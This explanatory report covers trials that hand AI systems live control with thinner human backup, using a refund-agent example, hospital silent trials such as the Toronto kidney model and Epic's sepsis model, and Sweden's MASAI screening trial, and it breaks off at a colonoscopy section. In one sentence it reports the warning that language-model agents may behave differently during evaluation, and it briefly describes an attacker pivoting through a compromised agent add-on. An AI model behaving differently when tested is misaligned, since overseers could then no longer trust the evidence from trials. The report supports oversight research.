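# Trials that give AI live control with fewer people on standby

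## Three ways to run a trial, and what human backup is for

An organisation can test an AI system on real work in three main ways before relying on it for decisions that staff now make. In shadow mode, the system runs on current cases but its output does not affect them. In a staged handover, the system gains authority in steps, with less human checking at each step. Under live control, the system's decisions take effect without a person approving each one first.

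All three kinds of trial depend, to different degrees, on human backup, meaning people who can notice a failure, stop the system and do the work themselves. Organisations often buy the system to save the money that backup costs, so they cut backup, sometimes while the trial is still running. Any such cut is called thinning, whether it leaves fewer people, fewer reviews or people who are out of practice.

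Many companies now face this choice as they pilot AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with some freedom in how they do so. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber security agencies from five countries advise organisations to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The risk of a task can be hard to judge from outside. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling add-on in a customer support agent and from there reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

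For example, an online electronics retailer might receive 1,000 refund requests a day and have ten clerks who decide 100 each. The retailer then buys an AI agent that reads the customer's message, looks up the order and the delivery record, decides whether to approve the refund, and sends the money if it does.

### Shadow mode

The clerks still decide all 1,000 requests. The agent works through the same requests alongside them, and the software logs its verdicts and holds back its payments. Doctors call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* defines it similarly, as running a model on current patients in real time while clinicians cannot see its predictions. For agents, the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds the technical condition that the agent may read real inputs but may not write to outside systems or do anything irreversible.

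The retailer learns how often the agent and the clerks disagree, and on which requests. It also learns about problems in its own operations. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), on agents in small and medium-sized companies, reports that shadow mode reveals missing data, fragile links between systems, needless escalations and hidden correction work by employees. A clerk who routinely fixes mistyped order numbers, a task no manual mentions, is doing such work. Laboratory tests miss many of these problems. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment with upgrades to embodied agents (AI systems that act through a robot's body) in which isolated testing found 60% of the detected faults and shadow mode found the other 40%. One class of fault, unstable retrying, appeared only under live timing. The 40% figure applies to the faults in that experiment, and the share could be quite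 different for refunds.

When the agent and a human disagree, the human may be the one who is wrong, so someone has to decide who was right. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI that extracted quality measures from hospital records, in which the human had made the mistake in nearly half of the mismatches.

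Shadow mode cannot show what happens once the agent's output takes effect. If the agent would have asked a customer for a photo of the broken screen, the message is never sent, no photo comes back, and the log ends at the first step. Fraudsters cannot probe the agent for weaknesses because it isn't paying out any money, and the clerks have not had to catch any of its mistakes. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also warn that agents built on language models may behave differently during an evaluation.

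The retailer bears the cost, since it pays for ten clerks and an agent. The agent's errors are only recorded in a log. Customers are as exposed to the clerks' errors as they were before.

### Staged handover

Here the agent might begin by drafting decisions that a clerk approves one by one. Next it would pay claims under £50 itself, and clerks would check a sample the same day. Later the limit would rise to £500 and the sample would shrink. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* (2026) recommends a similar path for laboratories: silent evaluation, then a pilot with explicit human approval, limited privileges and a tested fallback, and only then full deployment. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests other ways to limit a step: by the share of requests, the group of users, the tools and the number of times the agent may use them.

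*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that help run computer services, says an agent should advance to the next step based on the authority it has already exercised, and that the capability of its underlying model is no substitute. It also says the system should return to shadow mode if unsupported actions increase or the monitoring data changes.

Each step of a staged handover shows how real customers respond and whether the agent passes the right cases to a person, but it is weak evidence about the next step. Even after thousands of correct decisions on phone cases, the retailer knows little about how the agent will handle laptops. The approval step has another weakness, which Poursoltan and colleagues point out for doctors who review AI drafts. When the reviewer changes nothing, it is unclear whether the draft was right or the reviewer did not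 look hard. They also deny that every use must move past this step, and think that for many uses it may always be right to have a person review each output.

Errors now reach some customers and cost the retailer some money, and the limits of the step put a ceiling on both.

### Live control

Under live control, the agent decides all 1,000 requests, and its decisions move real money. Clerks see the cases it refers to them, and perhaps a sample of the rest. The late steps of a staged handover are also live control, on a smaller scale. A retailer that starts with live control skips the earlier steps, where it could have checked whether its limits, alarms and fallback work.

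Only live control shows how the whole arrangement works when customers learn what the agent accepts and a smaller staff must handle the requests it doesn't resolve. But clerks no longer decide the same requests as the agent, so the comparison that shadow mode provided is lost. Some customers will complain about a wrong refusal, but hardly anyone will complain about a refund they should not have received.

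Customers therefore bear the initial cost of a wrong refusal, and the retailer bears the cost of a wrong payment. The law then shifts part of the customers' cost to the retailer. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority gives refunds as an example of what agents can do, and says businesses are responsible for an agent as they would be for an employee, even if another firm supplied the agent. It adds that a business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate the customers.

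### Recovery and the time it takes

Suppose a change in product codes leads the agent to approve claims for goods that customers never sent back. One decision in a hundred is now wrong, which makes ten errors a day, each costing £500. Recovery takes four steps.

Before people on standby can step in, someone must notice the failure. This is harder with agents than with ordinary software, which tends to halt with an error message. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) describe agents that fail silently. A wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many later decisions have built on it.

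Then someone must stop the agent with a kill switch (a control that halts it at once) or a rollback to the earlier version. Google's *Incident Response*, a chapter of a handbook on running online services, puts this before any search for the cause. A rollback is crude, but engineers can use it before they understand what went wrong.

The requests keep arriving, so the clerks must carry on the work by hand. Someone must also repair the damage. Rollback restores the agent's configuration but leaves its effects on the outside world in place, as *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* explains, so an organisation also needs procedures for compensating actions. Here that means finding the wrong payments and asking for the money back.

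Human backup has done its job if

time to notice + time to stop + time to carry on + time to repair < time until serious harm.

The sum is cautious, since some steps can overlap. Some harms also last longer than others. The retailer's losses stop growing once the agent stops, but a customer who needs the money for rent keeps waiting until the clerks get to the claim.

Engineers have used this inequality for a long time. In chemical plants the right-hand side is called process safety time, the period between a failure and the hazardous event if no safety function acts. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it by dividing the gap between the alarm level and the dangerous level by the speed of change. By this method, if the retailer regards a loss of £20,000 as serious and loses £5,000 a day, it has four days from the first wrong payment. Car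 makers apply the same idea under the safety standard ISO 26262. According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), the time to detect a fault plus the time to reach a safe state must be less than the time from the fault to the hazardous event.

Sometimes no human can act fast enough to meet the condition. The industry guideline that Akintoye and Harrow use allows an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. They simulated several failures in a column that purifies xylene, a petrochemical. All of them became dangerous well before that time was up, so an alarm that relies on an operator's response could not count as protection.

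The response must also be quick enough under worst-case conditions, as EEMUA, a body for industrial equipment users, specifies in its definition of process safety time. For an office, the worst case may be a weekend. In May 2017 a developer at Google noticed odd traffic from a new release of the company's voice assistant and halted the rollout at 25% of users. The team misread the cause and resumed. The release reached all Google Home speakers on Saturday 3 June, when developers were not readily available, and users lost half of their requests that weekend. By then the team had stopped the symptoms more than once, but the problem kept returning until someone found the cause.

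### Three kinds of thinning

With fewer reviews, errors take longer to notice. If the agent makes N decisions a day, a share e of them is wrong, and clerks review a random share s, then a clerk reviews the first wrong one after about 1/(N × e × s) days on average. Having fewer people per case also slows the response, because the same clerks must answer the alarm, take over the queue and recheck old decisions. The two effects multiply. The table works this out for the retailer, on the generous assumptions that clerks recognise every error they see and that a recheck takes as long as a fresh decision.

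| Clerks | Share reviewed | Average wait until a clerk sees an error | Decisions to recheck by then | Days to recheck them, doing nothing else | New requests left undecided per day with the agent off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | all | 2.4 hours | 100 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 day | 1,000 | 3.3 | 700 |
| 1 | 1 in 50 | 5 days | 5,000 | 50 | 900 |

With one clerk, the retailer passes its four-day limit before anyone sees a problem, while with ten it is safe but saves nothing on staff.

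Real clerks do not recognise every error. According to the UK Health and Safety Executive's *Control systems*, engineers typically assume that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. Two people working independently would then both fail one time in a hundred. Colleagues who look at the same screen and trust the same agent are less independent, so they would both fail more often than that, but an organisation that goes from two people to one still loses some protection.

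The third kind of thinning is lost practice, which does not show up on a staffing plan. All ten clerks may still be there, but if none of them has decided a difficult claim for a year, each step takes longer, and understanding the problem probably suffers most.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of how automation leaves operators out of practice. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, yet leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operators then have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

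Taking over needs skill, and skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may no longer have it. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not work, so they need to be more skilled than average. Their knowledge fades too, because people quickly recall only what they use often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the result. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which a later generation would not have. Researchers have since looked for such losses among doctors who work with AI.

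The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Operators who controlled plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

Watching the machine is no easier. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that people can effectively watch a source of information on which little happens for only about half an hour. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. People also become less watchful when a system nearly always works, and this automation complacency was a central issue after Uber's fatal crash in Tempe in 2018. And if the organisation installed the machine because it decides better than the operator, it is odd to ask the operator to judge its decisions.

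She recommended a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to shut themselves down where that is simple and cheap. Her last irony is that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training its operators.

The part about knowledge applies to refunds too. New clerks learned what a normal claim looks like by handling easy ones, which the agent now takes. Some other parts don't apply, because a clerk needs no fine motor control and the retailer can safely halt payments for an afternoon.

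### What a run without failures proves

Even if the agent's first 250 refunds are all correct, its true error rate may not be zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, address the same problem for surgeons who report operations without complications. They use a rule from the statistician Hanley: if none of n cases shows the failure, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most about 3/n. For 250 refunds, that limit is about 1.2%.

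If each case fails with probability p, independently of the others, then all n succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of no failures solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For n above 30, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

The limit is 3/250, or 1.2%, for 250 clean cases and 0.3% for 1,000. At the retailer's volume, these rates would mean twelve and three wrong decisions a day. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the retailer would need 30,000 clean cases, which is a month of all its requests. The limit is the worst case that fits the data, and the true rate may be far lower. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending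 on the series.

The rule's assumptions fit agents poorly. Agents' errors often share a cause, such as one misread product code, so 1,000 refunds from a quiet month provide less evidence than 1,000 independent trials. The rule also assumes that someone would have seen a failure. If reviewers catch only half of the errors, the limit doubles, to 2.4% after 250 cases. The count also applies only to the system as tested. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* advises organisations to consider fresh validation after a change to the model, its instructions or its permissions. A change in staffing belongs on that list if the failures that matter are the ones people did not catch.

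### Why thin the backup during a trial at all

There is a serious argument for running the trial with three clerks, since that is how many the retailer means to have when it runs the agent. A trial with ten tests a different arrangement, in which the clerks intercept errors before customers see them, stay in practice because they review claims all day, and can clear any backlog by evening. However well it goes, it cannot show whether three would manage. If the retailer waits until after the trial to find out, the first real test of thin staffing will happen when nobody is measuring. Poursoltan and colleagues' list of things to measure supports this argument. Once an AI system acts without prior review, they put particular weight on whether it escalates the right cases and how much work it leaves for people. A trial in which people approve everything gives little direct evidence on either.

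By contrast, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the national cyber agencies' advice to plan for "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains" until methods for securing and evaluating agents mature. Cutting standby staff can also distort the trial's results. Three clerks do fewer reviews than ten and so find fewer errors, which can make the trial look better even when the agent is just as bad. The retailer would need someone outside the smaller team to count the failures.

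Despite these objections, the argument for thinning still holds in a narrower form. It supports letting three clerks run the refunds for a while, but not dismissing the other seven or letting them get out of practice before the result is in.

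## Hospital silent trials: running the AI beside staff who do not see it

A silent trial, which is what doctors call shadow mode, does not change a hospital's human backup. Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children ran one in 2020 on a model that had looked accurate in development. The model did no better than chance on new patients, and the hospital learned this before any doctor had relied on it.

### A kidney model in Toronto

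Infants with hydronephrosis have a swollen kidney because urine does not drain properly. The swelling goes away by itself in some infants, but others need an operation. To find out which, doctors typically repeat an ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some children also have a scan that involves a radioactive tracer, a needle and a catheter. *The silent trial* describes a model that estimates the probability of an obstruction from ultrasound images. Its developers hoped it would spare some children the invasive tests and help doctors operate sooner on those who needed surgery.

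The researchers had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children and tested the model on a random fifth of them. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen obstructed kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unobstructed one. The model's AUROC was 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

From August to December 2020, doctors saw children in the clinic as usual while a separate research team ran the model on the ultrasound images from each visit and recorded its predictions. The team later looked up which children had gone on to have surgery.

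Other hospitals have automated this work. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches a laboratory's records for new cases at set intervals, sends each microscope slide to a cancer model once, and logs the results and failures. Three institutions have used it. The log can reveal problems that don't show up in old data, such as slides that are missing when the model is due to run or results that arrive too late to be useful.

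The doctors in Toronto did not see the predictions, which protected the children from an unproven model and kept the model from influencing its own test results. The team counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had an operation, so a surgeon who operated because of a high score would have made the prediction count as correct. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) asks evaluators to show that a model had no influence on care, or to keep a comparison group for whom staff see no signals. Even with blinding, surgery is an imperfect measure of obstruction, because the decision to operate also depends on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes.

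In the silent trial, the model labelled all 523 kidneys as obstructed, including the 387 that were not. The team suspected three causes. The new patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks instead of 61. More of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. The images also looked different, even after the same cropping and adjustment. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped.

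The main cause was the file format. The model had learned from JPEG files, which discard fine detail to save space, but the new images were PNG files, which keep it. Converting the new images to JPEG restored most of the lost accuracy.

| Test | AUROC | Obstructed kidneys flagged | Unobstructed kidneys correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial, original model | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
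| Same scans, with age and side added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans, images saved as JPEGs | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

The team then retrained the model on the old and new scans together and ran a second silent trial on 711 new scans. This trial needed new patients because the team had used the first one to find the fix, and testing on the same scans would have overstated the model's accuracy. The retrained model caught nearly every obstructed kidney but still raised a false alarm for almost half of the others, so only about one in five flagged kidneys was obstructed. Many children had several scans, which the team treated as independent cases, so the evidence is weaker than if each scan had come from a different child. The model was ready for a clinical trial in which doctors see its output, but it was far from ready to make decisions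 alone.

Recovery took little effort because the doctors had been treating the children all along, so nobody had to stop the model, take over its work or undo its effects. The team also used the time to survey families. Of the 44 who answered, 68% supported the use of AI in their care, while some of the others feared that it would replace contact with the doctor.

### The Epic sepsis model

If the kidney model had gone straight into use, doctors would probably have noticed within days that it flagged everyone, but a mediocre model is harder to spot. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted one from Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, before it had adequate independent testing. The model, which Epic released in 2018, scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within hours or days.

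In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model. They compared the model's scores with which patients developed sepsis, across 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63. Epic's fact sheet had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

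Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) restate the results for an alert threshold of 6 in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The model flagged 18% of all hospital stays and caught 33% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Other hospitals got better results, including an AUROC of 0.83 in a study that used a different definition of sepsis.

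Part of the trouble was that the original model had been picking up doctors' own suspicions. It used antibiotics as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients that examined this problem. Dutta and colleagues report that the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers counted only predictions from before treatment began.

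Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. It fell only slightly when they counted just the predictions made before doctors suspected sepsis.

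With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital cannot simply copy another's setting.

An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that a critical meta-analysis of the company's tools had mostly covered first-generation models, and pointed to the 2026 validation. But in August 2025, more than 100 organisations still used the first-generation sepsis model, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new one.

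Wong and colleagues write that the ideal test would have run both versions silently at the same time. They could not do this because the hospitals already depended on the models for patient care. It is hard to return a system to shadow mode once staff rely on it. Instead, they let the new version trigger the alerts and ran the old one silently alongside it.

Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States, tested the second version before deciding whether to use it. Between March and August 2024, the model scored patients in nine hospitals every 15 minutes, and the software stored the scores but hid them from staff. Dutta and colleagues then evaluated the scores across 198,494 hospital visits. The AUROC was 0.89 for the definition of sepsis the group had used to train the model, and 0.85 and 0.94 for two other common definitions. A hospital that tests against only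 one definition could therefore overestimate or underestimate the model's performance.

Before any alert reached a nurse, the trial also gave the managers an estimate of the work the alerts would create. At one threshold the model caught 82% of cases and flagged 21% of all visits. That comes to about 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals, and about 29 of those patients had sepsis.

### What silent trials usually measure

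Lana Tikhomirov of Adelaide University and colleagues searched three databases for silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reports that 75 of the 891 articles they found qualified. The 75 studies came from 16 countries, according to Campanella and colleagues. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUROC. Far fewer checked the AI's output against what was really wrong with the patients, and those that did varied widely in how thoroughly they checked. The studies also included relatively little on how staff would work with the AI, or on the views of the people it would affect.

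By this standard the Toronto trial was unusually thorough, since it followed patients to surgery, compared subgroups, timed the software and consulted families. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Tikhomirov says some of the trials used measures that were not clinically useful and others did the bare minimum. Hospitals have no formal guidelines for silent trials.

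An international group called CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, wants to write some. Its leader, Melissa McCradden, co-wrote both the Toronto paper and the scoping review, so much of the case for silent trials comes from one circle of researchers. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals use silent trials too rarely and too narrowly. Besides measuring accuracy, a hospital could use a silent trial to choose alert thresholds, check data security, test how the AI fits into daily work, look for unfair results among local patients and involve those patients in the evaluation.

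Adelaide University's *Project CANAIRI* calls this wider version a "translational trial" and adds human factors, law, cost and environmental effects to the list. The group plans to agree on standards through an international consensus process. McCradden would eventually like silent trials to become mandatory. She calls the silent trial an "algorithm graveyard", where a hospital can reject tools that don't work before spending money to introduce them.

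Attention to human factors in silent trials would fill a gap. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (López Medina, 2026) reviewed 46 sets of guidance and found that only about a quarter addressed human oversight, the lowest share of any ethical principle in the review. But even a wider silent trial can't show some things about human backup, because they become visible only when staff see the AI's output and act on it.

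### How staff react to advice

A log of predictions cannot show what a doctor would have done with them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which 259 clinicians judged patient cases. Some worked alone, some saw every AI prediction, and some used a version that withheld all of the AI's wrong predictions along with some correct ones. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from bad advice overall, but it also led clinicians to miss more cases, a harm that a silent trial would not have revealed. Perhaps some of them took the lack of a warning as reassurance.

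Singapore General Hospital tried a compromise between a silent trial and live use with a chatbot that advises on patients before surgery. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes how five nurses and five junior doctors made their decisions as usual before putting their questions to the chatbot. They then recorded whether its answers matched the decisions they had made in consultation with a senior doctor. This lets the people who will use the tool judge it, and no patient's care depends on its answers. It doesn't show whether they would reject a confident wrong answer if they saw it before deciding.

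Better predictions may also fail to help patients. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested better outcomes from the Epic model. In that study, the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced the alerts. But the study compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. Staff may have become more aware of sepsis and diagnosed milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved nobody.

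### How the AI's actions change later cases

Once staff act on alerts, they change the data the hospital uses to judge the AI. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops organ damage, the hospital may count a correct warning as a false alarm. Alerts can also be wrongly counted as correct. Wong and colleagues' study counts a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help the patient meet the definition. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the new model's accuracy, although sepsis rates did not change after the model was introduced, which suggests the effect was small.

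A silent trial avoids both distortions because staff do not see the AI's output, but this also means it cannot show whether they will occur in live use. The hospital needs a separate comparison of patients treated with and without the alerts, as *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* recommends. Evidence from live use is still scarce. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found only 18 studies of any kind that met its criteria for evaluating clinical AI after development, and only some of those monitored systems in live use.

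### Whether a smaller team could cope

Like the retailer's trial with all ten clerks, a silent trial cannot show whether fewer people could do the work. At Mass General Brigham, the trial predicted how many patients the alerts would flag, but no nurse had to leave another patient to check on a flagged one. Staff also found sepsis in patients the model had missed. If the hospital later cut staff because of the model's accuracy, it would lose some of that protection without having measured its value.

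Cutting staff could make the AI less accurate. The original Epic model did better when doctors had already started to act on their suspicions, so it partly depended on the people it was supposed to help. With fewer doctors on the ward, those actions would come later or not at all. The same could happen at the retailer whose refund agent reads notes that clerks leave on an order. An agent that looked accurate in shadow mode, with ten clerks writing notes, might do much worse with three.

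A hospital can use a silent trial to roughly estimate the risk of cutting staff. It could look up who caught each case the AI missed, and how, and check whether that person would still be there under the new staffing plan. But to learn whether fewer people are enough, it has to run part of the service with fewer people and compare the results with those from the rest.

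## Swedish breast screening: one radiologist with AI against two without

Researchers in south-west Sweden compared two ways of reading mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). A computer randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. Two radiologists read the images in one group, while in the other an AI system scored each image and a single radiologist read most of them. The researchers therefore tested a staffing cut together with the software meant to make it safe.

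### Who read the images

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because one may miss a small tumour. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites an estimate that the second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women. This small gain requires twice as much reading, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

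In the control group, two radiologists read the images without AI, which was the usual care. The second could see what the first had concluded, as is normal in the region. Either could refer a difficult image to a meeting, where two radiologists decided together whether to recall the woman for further tests.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Mammograms scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scoring 10 went to two. Each score was meant to cover about a tenth of all mammograms, but only 7% scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program could mark suspicious spots, but the radiologists were told to look at the image themselves before switching the marks on.

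A radiologist still decided whether to recall each woman. The AI had live control only over whether a second radiologist would look.

### What happened to the women

Lång and colleagues published interim results for the first 80,000 women. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group (46,345) than in the control group (83,231). At 50 mammograms an hour, that would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

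Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that the cut was still 44% at the end of the trial. Screening also detected 29% more cancers in the AI group, with almost the same number of false alarms.

Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some are treated for tumours that would never have harmed them, and the treatment itself does harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which screening fails to find and doctors diagnose between rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026).

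| Measure | AI, mostly one radiologist | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

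The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, or about 82 against 93. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so it was not statistically significant. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group without AI, a statistically significant difference.

That share can also rise if screening finds more tumours that would never have caused harm. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared between rounds. The next round of screening might have caught some of the others, and some may never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. They found no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive kind that is most likely to be harmless. This suggests earlier detection, but confirming it will take results from later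 screening rounds.

### What non-inferiority means

To establish non-inferiority, the researchers had to show only that the smaller team was not worse by more than a margin they had fixed in advance. Weighing missed cancers against the work saved, they set the margin at 20% more interval cancers than in the control group.

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates is 1.55/1.76, or 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the limit of 1.20, so the AI arrangement passed. The data are compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to 18% more. An 18% increase would be roughly one extra case per 3,000 women screened.

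A small trial that finds no significant difference proves little, because it would probably have missed a real one. A non-inferiority trial has to be large enough to rule out the harm in question. Interval cancers are so rare that Lång and colleagues planned to enrol 100,000 women. The conclusion also depends on the margin, and with one of 10% the same data would not have shown non-inferiority.

The online retailer could copy this design by randomly sending each refund request either to the full team or to the agent and a smaller team. At 1,000 requests a day, the retailer would reach 100,000 requests in 100 days. It would also need an equivalent of interval cancers, such as errors found in a later audit of refunds that nobody questioned at the time.

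The trial changed the AI and the staffing together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. No group had two radiologists with AI for every image, so a second radiologist might have found some of the cancers that one radiologist with AI missed. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which one radiologist with AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists without it. ScreenTrustCAD compared the arrangements on the same women's mammograms, whereas most women in MASAI's AI group had no second radiologist.

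### Why the cut was fairly safe

At least one radiologist read every image, and the trial dropped the second reader only for images that the AI scored from 1 to 9. In the interim results, these images made up 92% of the AI group but contained only 36 of its 244 detected cancers. Among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found six cancers. The researchers had reason to expect this, because in studies of old mammograms the same version of the AI had given a score of 10 to between 87% and 90% of screen-detected cancers.

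In those studies, however, the AI had given a score of 10 to only 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening, and had rated the rest lower. A low score was therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears from the count of detected cancers, and researchers needed the trial's follow-up to find out what the smaller team had missed.

The control group made harm easier to recognise because both groups in MASAI attended the same clinics over the same months. A clinic that switches to one reader without a control group and then sees more interval cancers cannot easily tell whether the switch caused the increase. The researchers also monitored the overall recall rate, since a drop could mean that radiologists were missing cancers. They could halt the trial if detection in the AI group fell to 3 per 1,000 women.

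That last safeguard was loose, given that the usual detection rate was about 5 per 1,000, and it came late, in September 2022, after more than three quarters of the women had been screened. The results on interval cancers came years later. A control group can help an organisation find out that using fewer people has done harm, but not necessarily in time to protect the people in the trial.

The clinic also kept its human backup. Only radiologists with more than two years of experience in breast imaging could read alone, and 15 of the clinic's 16 met that requirement. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so they all continued to practise without AI. The software failed to analyse 342 mammograms, which received the usual double reading instead.

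### What the trial did not test

Those 342 failures were less than 1% of the AI group's mammograms, and the clinic still had enough radiologists to read them. If a clinic had cut its reading capacity by 44% and the AI went down for a week, it would need about 1.8 times its remaining capacity to return to double reading. Otherwise, it could delay the results or have one radiologist read each image without AI, an arrangement MASAI did not test.

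The trial used one make of scanner and one version of the AI. A software update can change which women get a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the trial's version with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. This update was probably an improvement, but the next one may not be. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers could test later versions on them. Such a test is much cheaper than another trial, but it would not show how radiologists react to the new scores.

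The trial also could not show how radiologists would behave after years with the AI. During the trial, they still used their own judgment. They were told to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of them. Complacency about low scores would be harder to detect, because a radiologist who barely looks at a normal image usually reaches the right answer. Lång and colleagues warn that over-reliance could grow once studies show the AI to be safe. The review *Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs* reports a concern that radiologists who leave normal mammograms to AI may become less familiar with what normal looks like.

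### Do doctors get worse without the AI?

The best-known evidence on lost practice comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths. Some of these, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their patients in whom they find at least one adenoma. It is a common measure of performance because doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

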